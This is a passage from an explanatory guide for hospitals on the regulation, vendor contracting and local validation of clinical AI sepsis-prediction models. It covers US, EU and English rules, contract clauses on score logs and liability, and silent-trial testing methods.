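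Device status therefore mainly gives the hospital questions to ask the vendor. If the vendor has authorization, the hospital should get the intended use and compare it with its own plan. A hospital that connects a score to pagers when the vendor meant it as a list for daily review is using it in a way the FDA didn't examine. If the vendor has no authorization, the hospital should ask for its reasoning in writing, criterion by criterion. If the vendor can't explain how a sepsis alarm meets the fourth criterion, the hospital can conclude that no regulator has checked the alarm's accuracy figures. Device status also gives the hospital one direct duty, which is to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

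### The ban on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. It applies to nearly every American hospital because they take Medicare and Medicaid. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a provision on "patient care decision support tools", defined as any tools, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. This includes a vendor's sepsis model, a readmission score and a paper chart, whether or not the FDA regards them as devices.

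The provision forbids a hospital to discriminate through such tools on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 1, 2025, it has also required the hospital to make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

What counts as reasonable depends on the hospital. When HHS issued the rule, it said its investigators may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A large system with its own informatics department must therefore do more than a rural hospital with 25 beds. Neither is excused because a vendor built the model, since the duty applies to hospitals that use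 these tools.

The Section 1557 rule concerns accuracy only where it differs between groups. A sepsis score that misses two thirds of cases in every group does not violate the rule, but one that works well for younger adults and badly for older ones might. Tuttle and colleagues found that the second version of Epic's model ranked patients over 69 less accurately than patients overall. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish in older patients with several illnesses, so that gap does not prove discrimination. But if age is among the inputs, the hospital has to look into the gap and decide whether a different threshold or an additional check would help. This requires calculating sensitivity and PPV by group, and the same analysis gives the overall figures, so in practice Section 1557 is the strongest federal reason for a hospital to test a model.

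The HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule by investigating complaints and reviewing hospitals' compliance. It usually seeks a corrective agreement, and its most severe penalty is cutting off federal funds. Patients can also sue under the statute.

The provision still applied in late 2026, but HHS has narrowed a related rule. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a final rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, color and national origin in federally funded programs. HHS no longer uses disparate impact, meaning an unequal effect without proof of intent, to establish a violation of Title VI. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. A challenge to a model whose errors fall mostly on one racial group may therefore be harder to win, because hospitals rarely deploy a sepsis score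 intending to discriminate. How far the change affects Section 1557 is unsettled, and a hospital would be unwise to stop checking for such errors because of it.

### A disclosure rule about to lapse

Another federal rule was meant to give hospitals the information for such checks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so the certification conditions reach almost the whole market.

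Since January 2025, a vendor whose certified record offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about it, which the rule calls source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), they cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, its known limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plan for maintaining it. The vendor has also had to apply risk management to the tool. The rule required the vendor to disclose what it knew about the model but didn't require the model to be accurate. For some items, including results from outside hospitals, a vendor without the information could mark it as unavailable, though the hospital could still learn from such an entry that nobody had validated the model externally.

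ONC has now repealed the source attributes and the risk management requirement. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026, and the repeal takes effect on December 28. Until then, both requirements still bind vendors, and a hospital has a few weeks to save the disclosures for every model it runs. Pennic (2026) writes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that vendors will also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor drift, the loss of accuracy as patients, data or care change.

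ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. The first point is probably true, but it is a weak argument for the removal. Nonalgorithmic notes that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some explained that the real readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. A committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis model has time to read a page on its training data.

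The last argument is incomplete, because many prediction tools in the health record fall outside FDA device review, and the non-discrimination rule does not address a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone. After December 28, no federal rule will require anyone to disclose or check the accuracy of a readmission score that neither covers. Repeal also makes Section 1557 harder to comply with, because hospitals could easily check the disclosures to see whether a model's inputs included race, sex or age. The hospital will then have to ask for this information, and it can insist on an answer only if its contract gives it that right.

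### General hospital rules and state law

Medicare's quality requirement may cover algorithms even though it never mentions them. To take part in Medicare, a hospital must run a continuing, data-driven program to assess and improve the quality of its care. Federal surveyors and accrediting bodies enforce the requirement, and a hospital that fails badly can lose its Medicare payments. A hospital that relies on an alert to find sepsis would struggle to explain why its quality program tracks infections and falls but has never counted the cases the alert missed.

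Since 2013, New York regulations have required hospitals to maintain protocols for recognizing and treating sepsis early and to report data on their cases to the state. A hospital may use a vendor's model as part of its protocol, but it remains responsible for recognizing sepsis if the model doesn't flag it.

The newer state laws on AI in health care mostly require disclosure and human review. In Texas, for example, a statute in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they review the resulting records and tell patients about the use. Another, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a patient's care by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties under both. Neither requires the provider to measure how often the AI is right,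 so a hospital could comply with both while using an alert that does no better than chance.

Colorado's more ambitious AI Act of 2024 would have required organizations that deploy high-risk systems to run risk management programs and assess the systems' impact every year. It exempted health care recommendations that a clinician must act on, but only if the system was not high-risk, so it was unclear whether a sepsis alert would be exempt. In 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026, while they considered changes. A hospital in Colorado should check the current text before it builds a program around the 2024 version.

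### Voluntary guidance, and how it reaches a courtroom

The most specific American instructions on accuracy come from private bodies. The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, and the federal government accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets Medicare's conditions. In September 2025, the Joint Commission published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit group of health systems, technology companies and researchers. The guidance covers seven areas: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

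Before buying a model, hospitals that follow this guidance ask the vendor how it was tested and whether the test patients resembled their own. They confirm that it works locally before relying on it. After go-live they keep checking its performance, more closely for tools that bear directly on decisions about patients, such as sepsis alerts. They check again when the vendor updates the model or the patient population changes. They also agree in advance whether the vendor or the hospital will do the monitoring, and set up a way to report errors to both.

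The guidance sets no minimum AUROC, sample size or fixed interval between tests, so two hospitals could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model. This flexibility is reasonable given how widely results differ between sites, but a hospital can satisfy the wording with a cursory annual review.

Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance to be accredited. When the two organizations released it, they announced that more detailed playbooks would follow, then a voluntary certification based on them. The certificate would attest to a hospital's procedures for managing AI, but it would not show that any particular model works on that hospital's patients.

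Voluntary standards can still carry legal weight in negligence cases, where the jury decides what a reasonably careful hospital would have done. The leading example is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. An 18-year-old football player had broken his leg, the cast cut off his circulation, and surgeons amputated the leg below the knee. His lawyers showed the jury the Joint Commission's accreditation standards, state licensing rules, and the hospital's bylaws. The hospital objected that only the custom of similar hospitals could define its duty. The court held that the jury could consider all three as evidence, though none was conclusive.

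A lawyer for a patient whose sepsis the model failed to flag could use the 2025 guidance in the same way, normally through an expert who explains that careful hospitals test such models locally. The hospital could answer that few hospitals its size do so. That helps, but it is not a complete defense, because American courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care. The guidance can also help the hospital, because records of a local test and regular monitoring are good evidence that it was careful, even if the model missed a patient. The guidance dates from September 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a hospital should have done in 2022.

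The bylaws in *Darling* were the hospital's own, so a hospital's internal policies can be used against it. If a hospital adopts a policy of quarterly checks and then skips them, a plaintiff can cite that policy as a standard the hospital failed to meet. The hospital is better off promising an annual check and carrying it out.

### The European Union and England

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties directly on hospitals as "deployers", meaning organizations that use an AI system under their own authority. Its main requirements cover high-risk systems, which include AI in any medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law generally requires that assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis alert would almost certainly be high-risk.

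Article 26 of the Act requires a hospital that deploys a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system's operation and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, although member states decide how far public bodies can be fined.

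These duties come closer to addressing a model's accuracy than anything in American federal law, but they depend heavily on the vendor because Article 26 ties monitoring to the instructions for use. A hospital must calculate sensitivity every quarter if the instructions require it, but if they only require watching for malfunctions, it could comply without noticing that the model misses most cases. The requirement on input data helps a little, since a hospital that feeds the model incomplete lab results is at fault regardless of the instructions.

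None of this binds a hospital using an AI medical device yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2027, as the starting date for high-risk AI in regulated products, and August 2, 2026, for a separate list of high-risk uses that includes triage of emergency patients. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the first date to August 2, 2028, and the second to December 2, 2027. Most of the high-risk rules may never apply to medical devices, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to rely on device law instead.

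England has had a deployment standard, DCB0160, for much longer. It applies to health and care organizations that deploy health IT in the National Health Service (NHS), and a companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. Neither is specific to AI. The deploying organization must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. Before the system goes live, this officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm a patient, and a clinical safety case report, which presents evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable. The organization must keep both documents up to date while the system is in use and review them when the software or its use changes.

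For a sepsis score, one hazard in the log might be that the model gives a septic patient a low score and the nurse is reassured by it. The officer rates how severe and how likely the harm would be, then records what reduces the risk, such as a rule that nurses screen every patient regardless of the score. To estimate the likelihood honestly, the officer needs the model's sensitivity on local patients. In the invented figures used earlier, the model fails to flag 20 of 50 septic patients, so the hospital could hardly call the hazard rare. DCB0160 sets no accuracy threshold, but a named clinician has to sign an argument that the model is safe enough, and that argument is weak without a local test. The standard has no fines of its own and takes effect mainly through NHS contracts and procurement checks. A missing safety case would also count against the hospital in any inquiry after a death.

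The table lists the duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Duty | Source | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Seek authorization before selling a sepsis or deterioration alert | US device law, as the FDA reads it in its 2026 guidance | Binding on the vendor; the guidance itself is not binding |
| Report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device | FDA reporting rules | Binding on the hospital |
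| Avoid discrimination through decision support tools; identify tools that use protected traits and reduce the risk | Section 1557 | Binding on hospitals that receive federal money |
| Disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool and manage its risks | ONC certification rule | Binding on vendors of certified records until December 28, 2026 |
| Run a data-driven quality program | Medicare conditions of participation | Binding on participating hospitals; does not mention AI |
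| Maintain protocols for early recognition of sepsis | New York hospital regulations | Binding in New York; does not mention AI |
| Tell patients about AI used in their care and review its output | Texas statutes of 2025 and 2026 | Binding in Texas |
| Validate models locally and monitor them according to risk | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Voluntary, but usable as evidence in court |
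| Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, keep logs and report | EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding in the EU, but not yet in application for medical devices |
| Appoint a clinical safety officer; keep a hazard log and safety case | DCB0160 | Binding on NHS organizations in England |

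## What to secure in the contract with the vendor

The contract can secure the disclosures that federal rules will soon no longer require. It also largely determines whether a hospital can test the model itself. Testing requires comparing the model's scores with what later happened to the patients, so the hospital needs the score log, which records each score with its time, inputs and model version. If the scores are stored on the vendor's servers and the hospital has no right to copy them, its staff cannot measure the model's performance.

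In the invented example of 1,000 patients, a hospital that had kept only its 125 alerts could still calculate sensitivity and PPV, because its own records show who had sepsis. But AUROC, calibration and the effect of a lower threshold all depend on the scores of the 875 patients whom the model did not flag. The hospital also needs the time of each score to see whether the score rose before or after a doctor ordered antibiotics, and the model version to tell whether accuracy fell because of an update or because the patients changed.

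Hospitals rarely publish their vendor contracts, so most public information about usual terms comes from lawyers who negotiate these contracts and from the standard terms that AI companies post online. Lawyers' checklists are a good guide to which clauses exist, but they list what a client should ask for, which may be much more than vendors will accept.

### Before signing

Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 facts from the expiring federal rule into the purchase agreement and requiring the vendor to provide them again with every model update. For a risk score, the most revealing fact is probably the outcome label. Epic's first sepsis model used a label that timed onset by when clinicians intervened, so buyers had good reason to ask whether the alert would come too late to help.

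The hospital should also find out which kinds of hospitals supplied the training data, which years the data cover, and how the model performed at each test site and in each large group of patients. An average across sites is much less useful. For example, version 2 of the Epic model ranked patients much better at MetroHealth than at Michigan, and a buyer needs to know which of those two hospitals it resembles.

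In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello suggests asking what the tool did badly in testing, what the vendor would warn users about if it had to train them, and whether the hospital can speak to similar customers. In a hypothetical case she describes, a sepsis alert fails to flag a surgical patient with unusual baseline vital signs, and he dies. Before the hospital bought the alert, its nurses had screened every patient at the start of each shift. If the vendor had disclosed that the model was weak on such patients, the hospital could have had nurses keep screening them.

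The answers should go into the contract as an exhibit. Commercial agreements usually contain an "entire agreement" clause, which makes it hard to enforce anything a salesperson said or showed beforehand. Wong and colleagues received figures for version 2 of Epic's model in a video call. A hospital that relied on such figures when buying the model would find it hard to hold the vendor to them.

In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims it had made to hospitals. The Dallas company's generative AI drafts summaries of patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below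 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, a hallucination being false or misleading output. The two limits are equal. Without definitions, a hospital could not know which errors each rate counted, or whether the 100,000 were summaries, sentences or something else.

Paxton's office found the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might violate the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the agreement requires the company to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the agreement runs for five years and that the attorney general can rescind it on request after one year.

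The settlement was not financial, so a hospital that had already paid for the product would have had to rely on its own contract or sue. Although the case concerned generated text rather than a risk score, a buyer has the same problem when a vendor advertises an AUROC without saying how it counted cases.

### While the model is in use

The clause on score logs should cover every score, including those below the alert threshold, and let the hospital export them in bulk, in a format its analysts can read, without paying for each request. It should also set how long the vendor keeps the scores. If the model runs inside the hospital's own record system, the informatics staff may already have access to the scores, and the clause then mainly needs to guarantee the version history. The clause matters more when the product runs on the vendor's computers and sends back only a number.

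The hospital needs to know before the vendor changes its model. *Essential Checklist*, a 2025 guide from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, recommends that customers have the right to approve significant changes to the algorithm and that vendors report any decline in performance. The contract should define "significant", and a workable definition is any change to the weights, the inputs, the outcome label or the recommended threshold. The vendor should be free to install an urgent security fix immediately and explain it afterwards.

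A vendor's risk score can change because of a company the hospital has never dealt with. For example, the vendor might use another firm's large language model to pull symptoms out of nurses' notes and feed them into the score. If that firm replaces its model, the score's inputs can shift even though the vendor hasn't changed its own formula. A sample clause in ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* lists the language models in an exhibit and requires the customer's written approval before the vendor changes or adds one. But a vendor can't make another company keep an old model running, so in practice the hospital can expect advance notice, a period in which both models run side by side, and the right to switch the product off if the new model does worse.

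The contract should also permit a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data while clinicians don't see its scores. Some software licenses forbid customers to run benchmark tests, so permission is worth having in writing. The hospital is in a stronger position if it starts paying the full fee only after it has accepted the trial's results.

An audit right lets the hospital, or an independent reviewer it appoints, inspect the vendor's validation records, the complaints it has received and its list of known defects. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends such audits, along with access to version histories and results for subgroups. It also notes that oversight does not necessarily require unrestricted access to source code, which removes the most common objection to an audit.

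Other customers' results are valuable because the vendor may be the only party that hears from all of them. If ten hospitals find that a score fails on cancer wards, an eleventh will learn of it early only if the vendor tells it. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, suggests requiring vendors to notify providers of known defects or risks. The vendor may owe the other hospitals confidentiality, but it can share their results without naming them.

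### Freedom to publish

The Michigan researchers could warn other hospitals about Epic's first sepsis model because they were free to publish. Electronic record vendors used to restrict such warnings with what ONC (2022) calls "gag clauses", contract terms that keep customers from discussing problems with the software. Congress acted against these clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and ONC issued the detailed rule in 2020.

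The rule, eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, forbids developers of certified health IT to restrict communication about six subjects, including the software's usability and security, how a customer has used it, and relevant information about users' experiences with it. Protection is strongest for reports of a hazard or an adverse event to a government agency, an accrediting body or a patient safety organization. The vendor cannot object to these reports even if they contain confidential information.

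Outside such reports, a vendor may still keep customers from revealing parts of the software that users don't see, and it may restrict disclosures only as far as necessary to protect its intellectual property. It can also keep a hospital that helped test an unreleased product from disclosing what the hospital learned solely from that work. These exceptions do not cover a hospital's silent trial of a product already on the market.

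The six subjects do not explicitly include accuracy. A finding that an alert missed two thirds of a hospital's septic patients is probably protected as information about users' experience, but a paper that printed the model's weights probably would not be.

The rule was still in force in December 2026. ONC's deregulatory rule, issued in October, changes five other conditions that developers must meet, but not this one. A vendor may not make, renew or enforce a contract that violates this condition. If a contract from before mid-2020 still contains a gag clause, the vendor must remove it at the next renewal or amendment. Until then, the vendor must tell the customer every year that it will not enforce the clause.

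None of this binds a company that sells a sepsis score but no certified software. A hospital buying from such a company needs a contract clause that lets it publish its results and share them with the vendor's other customers. The hospital can reasonably offer the vendor an advance copy and a few weeks to point out errors, but the vendor should have no veto.

### When the model falls short

A performance floor is a level of accuracy below which the vendor has to act. In the sample warranty that ArentFox Schiff reproduces, the vendor promises "industry standard accuracy" as measured by metrics in an exhibit. No industry standard exists for the accuracy of a sepsis score, so the exhibit has to specify the minimum. For example, it might require a PPV of at least 15% at the threshold that catches 60% of septic patients. Version 2 of Epic's model would have met that floor at three of the four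 health systems that tested it, but not at Michigan, where its PPV was 13%.

The exhibit must also specify the outcome label and which scores count. At Michigan, the AUROC of Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.87 depending only on which scores were included, so if a contract promised only an AUROC of 0.75, both sides could claim to be right. The performance floor should apply to the hospital's own patients and be measured on an agreed schedule by an agreed method.

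The contract also needs deadlines for fixing an underperforming model. The hospital might give the vendor 30 days to find the cause and 90 to correct it, with a reduced fee in the meantime. The vendor can fairly ask for an exception if the hospital caused the problem, for instance by changing how its laboratory codes a test. But the vendor should still have to help investigate, because the hospital may not be able to find the cause without the vendor's knowledge of the model's inputs.

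If clinicians think an alert is dangerous, the contract should let the hospital switch the model off that day, on one ward or everywhere, even if the model still meets the agreed performance floor. Doing so should not breach a minimum-use commitment or cost the hospital a discount on the rest of its record system. The hospital should also be able to return to the previous version where that is technically possible.

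Foley & Lardner's *Key Contractual Considerations for Health AI and Hospital Collaborations* suggests that hospitals start with a short contract term and negotiate a right to exit if the tool misses agreed metrics. Startups prefer long terms because predictable revenue helps them raise money, and they may offer a discount in return. The discount is rarely worth a long commitment to a model that nobody has tested locally.

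When the contract ends, the hospital should receive its complete score logs and a description of each version of the model it used. Malpractice suits can come years after the injury, particularly when the patient was a child, and by then the vendor may have deleted the data or gone out of business.

### Disclaimers, caps and indemnity

A warranty is a promise about the product, and a disclaimer removes promises that the law would otherwise imply. Epstein Becker Green finds that most AI vendors expressly disclaim any warranty of accuracy for their outputs, and attributes this to the unpredictability of generative AI. That is a poor reason to disclaim the accuracy of a conventional risk score. A logistic regression like Epic's first model always gives the same output for the same inputs, and its vendor can measure how often it is right.

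KevinMD's *clinical ai liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) proposes reading each disclaimer as an instruction to the user. If a vendor accepts no responsibility for clinical decisions, the clinician has to check everything. Some disclaimers exclude the use the hospital is paying for. According to the review *Regulating the drafting fiction*, official Ontario guidance on AI that drafts clinical notes urges caution when a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", because health care is usually high risk. A hospital's lawyers should not approve a sepsis alert sold with a statement that it is not for emergencies.

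An indemnity is one party's promise to cover the other's losses from a claim, and a liability cap limits the total a party has to pay. In a hypothetical example, a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a sepsis alert. The model fails to flag a patient, treatment starts late, and she loses both legs. A jury awards her $4 million against the hospital, which spends another $400,000 on its defense. The hospital and the vendor agree that a defect in the model accounts for half of the $4.4 million.

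| Contract term | Vendor pays | Hospital and its insurer pay |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor disclaims all liability | $0 | $4.4 million |
| Indemnity capped at one year's fee | $200,000 | $4.2 million |
| Indemnity capped at three years' fees | $600,000 | $3.8 million |
| Indemnity for patient injury, no cap | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |

With the one-year cap, the vendor pays less than a tenth of the share it has accepted. State of AI reports that business software contracts usually cap liability at one year's fees, and that AI vendors' standard terms often cap it at one month's, which here would be less than $17,000. State of AI is an anonymous compilation, so this is weak evidence.

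The wording of the cap can reduce the amount further. If the cap applies to all claims over the life of the contract, the first injured patient's claim may exhaust it, and a faulty model can injure many patients in the same way. If the alert comes with the record system at no separate price, a cap based on the fees for that product could be close to zero.

Lawyers have several ways around a low liability cap. ArentFox Schiff describes "supercaps", higher limits for certain claims such as patient harm, and Morgan Lewis lists patient-safety events among the exclusions to consider. Exceptions to a cap for bodily injury are familiar enough that *ACORD* (2025), an expert-annotated collection of clauses for contract drafting, has a category for them.

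The exceptions to the indemnity need as much attention as the cap. Vendors typically try to exclude outputs from a model that the customer has modified or fine-tuned. But all four health systems in the largest test of Epic's version 2 had retrained it on their own patients, and using any score properly includes choosing a local threshold. The contract should say that retraining the model with the vendor's tools, or setting a threshold within the vendor's recommended range, does not count as a modification.

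The hospital also indemnifies the vendor. It is fair for the hospital to cover claims arising from its own misuse of the product or from data it had no right to supply, but some standard terms go much further. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) analyzed the terms of AI coding tools and found that Replit requires users to cover "any loss or damage" it incurs from their use of its platform. Anthropic's terms limit its total liability to the greater of the amount the customer paid and $100.

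These are online terms for programmers, and a hospital's negotiated contract would normally look different. But a hospital that accepted both kinds of clause would have an unlimited obligation to the vendor and almost no claim against it. A blanket indemnity also conflicts with the American Medical Association's view that each party should be accountable for its own part (reported in Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

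An uncapped indemnity from a startup with no money is worth little, so the hospital should require insurance too. ArentFox Schiff recommends cyber, technology errors and omissions, professional liability, and general liability insurance, with the hospital named as an additional insured. The hospital should read the exclusions as well as the certificate, because many technology and cyber policies don't cover bodily injury. In the example, a vendor with $1 million of suitable cover would have to pay the other $1.2 million itself. The hospital's own malpractice policy may also exclude liability the hospital took on by contract, which would leave its promise to indemnify the vendor uninsured.

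All these terms divide losses between the hospital and the vendor, but they don't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that a contract can allocate tasks and liability but can't override the status the Act assigns to a party based on the facts. In the EU, a hospital that counts as a deployer therefore keeps a deployer's duties, whatever the vendor has agreed to do for it.

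### Why vendors resist, and what a small hospital can get

According to Foley & Lardner, vendors usually open negotiations by saying that they supply only a tool and are not liable for how providers use it. A podcast by the security firm Clearwater on contracting in a major health system lists intellectual property, liability limits, indemnification and insurance among the terms vendors resist most.

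Some of this resistance is reasonable. A vendor does not control the hospital's data, its threshold or what a nurse does after an alert. It also sells the same model to many hospitals, so one defect could produce claims from all of them at once. A company cannot insure every customer's sepsis deaths for $200,000 a year each. Trade secrecy is a weaker argument, because a hospital can measure accuracy from scores, times and outcomes without seeing the formula. Epic also said in 2021 that its customers' administrators could see the formula.

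How much a hospital can obtain depends on the vendor. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello argues that hospitals are well placed to bargain because many vendors want to sell, often in exchange for patient data. This argument applies better to a startup looking for its first large customers than to the vendor of a hospital's record system, since a hospital is unlikely to replace that system over the terms for one risk score.

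Small buyers have less leverage and less legal help. Medical Economics' *Before you sign* (2026) reports that many physician practices sign AI agreements without clear answers about who is responsible if a recommendation contributes to an error. In *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice*, physicians asked whether they needed a lawyer to review a vendor's terms and where to find help evaluating them. A rural hospital in the same position is unlikely to get an uncapped indemnity.

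A hospital with little leverage should use it on terms the vendor can easily grant: written answers about the model's development, export of the score logs, notice of changes, and the right to switch the model off. A one-year term with no automatic renewal lets the hospital leave if the vendor refuses its other terms. Hospitals can also buy together. Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health body, ran a competitive process and published a list of nine approved vendors of AI note-taking software, so each small buyer has less to check itself.

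Some small American hospitals get their record system through a larger health system and have no direct contract with the vendor. Their agreement with the larger health system must require it to provide the logs and the notice of changes, but it can pass on only the rights it has obtained.

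## Testing the model on local patients before it goes live

Once the contract gives the hospital its score logs and permission for a silent trial, its analysts can test the model on the hospital's own patients before any nurse receives an alert. Most of the choices in this local validation include an option that makes the model look better than it will be on the ward. For example, an analyst who tries three definitions of sepsis and reports only the most favorable result will overstate the model's accuracy, even without lying. The hospital should therefore write down its choices before anyone calculates a result.

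One of the largest published examples comes from Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system based in Boston. Dutta and colleagues retrained version 2 of Epic's sepsis model there on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024.

### The outcome label

The hospital first has to decide which patients count as septic. American hospitals can choose among at least three definitions that a computer can apply to their records. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3. Medicare's quality reporting uses SEP-1, which combines signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed for surveillance, looks for sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same scores:

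| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters counted as sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a threshold balancing sensitivity and specificity | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time, in hours | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average PPV (also called precision) across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an area equal to the prevalence, so the baseline is higher for a more common outcome. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed best under Sepsis-3, the definition Epic trained it on, where its precision was highest. Compared with guessing, however, the model did best under SEP-1, where it was about 13 times better, against eight times under Sepsis-3 and six times under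 the CDC definition.

Depending on how sepsis is defined, a vendor could truthfully quote an AUROC of 0.94 for this model and a critic 0.85. The hospital should choose the definition closest to the condition it wants staff to treat, then report results under a second one as a check. Clinicians should also read some charts to confirm that the computer's labels are right. The Boston team reviewed 35 records. A random sample of that size would contain about one case of sepsis, so the hospital should deliberately include septic and flagged patients.

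### Past records or a silent trial

To replay past data, analysts run the model over stored records as if the patients were still in the hospital. A replay can cover several years in a few weeks. However, the time recorded for a value can be earlier than the time it became available. A nurse may enter the 8 a.m. vital signs at 10 a.m., and a lab result may carry the time of the blood draw even though nobody saw it for another hour. If the replay gives the model those values at their recorded times, the model's warnings will appear to come earlier than they could have in practice.

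A silent trial avoids this problem because the model receives data only as they arrive. It also tests the model's connection to the patient record. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the developers ran it silently on new patients. They found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had shifted. After corrections, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. A sepsis score can fail in a similar way if the laboratory reports a test under a code the software does not recognize.

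A sensible order is to run the model on past data first, which may be enough to reject a bad model, and then run a silent trial. If the hospital retrains the model on its own patients, it must test the retrained model on different patients, preferably later ones, because a model can fit chance patterns in the data it learned from. A hospital replacing version 1 of Epic's model can run version 2 silently while the old alerts stay on. The old alerts will still influence treatment during the trial, but the hospital may be unable to switch them off. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because their hospitals relied on the alerts for care.

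*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported AUROC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the model's output against what was actually wrong with the patients. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international group called Project CANAIRI is drafting guidance, and the group's leader wants silent trials to become mandatory.

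### Which patients and which scores to count

Hospitals should choose between per-stay and per-prediction figures based on how staff will use the score. In Boston, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction, using an eight-hour window for sepsis onset.

In their per-prediction analysis, Tuttle and colleagues assessed every patient hourly, starting at the second hour after arrival. Each time, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. This takes more work than a per-stay analysis, and the hospital should fix the length of the windows in advance.

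The mix of patients can also make a model look more accurate. In the Boston trial, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Only 374 of those 135,163 visits involved sepsis, and the model ranked them very well (AUROC 0.92), presumably because a patient with a sprained ankle is easy to tell from one with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of the septic cases, the AUROC was 0.75. The overall AUROC of 0.89 is a fair measure for an alert that will screen everyone who arrives, but hospitals can learn little from it about how well the model ranks patients sick enough to be admitted.

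Accuracy also depended on where the patient was when the model made its prediction. The per-prediction AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute the decline to sicker patients being more alike. A hospital that plans to use the alert in one kind of unit needs accuracy figures for that unit.

The hospital should count septic patients without a usable score as missed cases. Wong and colleagues left such patients out, and Tuttle and colleagues left out 119 stays in which the first score came only when sepsis began. Researchers can justify these exclusions when they want to study the model in isolation, but the hospital needs to know how many of its septic patients the alert would have reached in time.

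### Scores from after clinicians had acted

To check for label leakage, the hospital can repeat the test that Kamran and colleagues ran at Michigan, discarding every score produced after the first order that suggests someone suspected sepsis. It should add to their list any other orders its own doctors place when they suspect sepsis.

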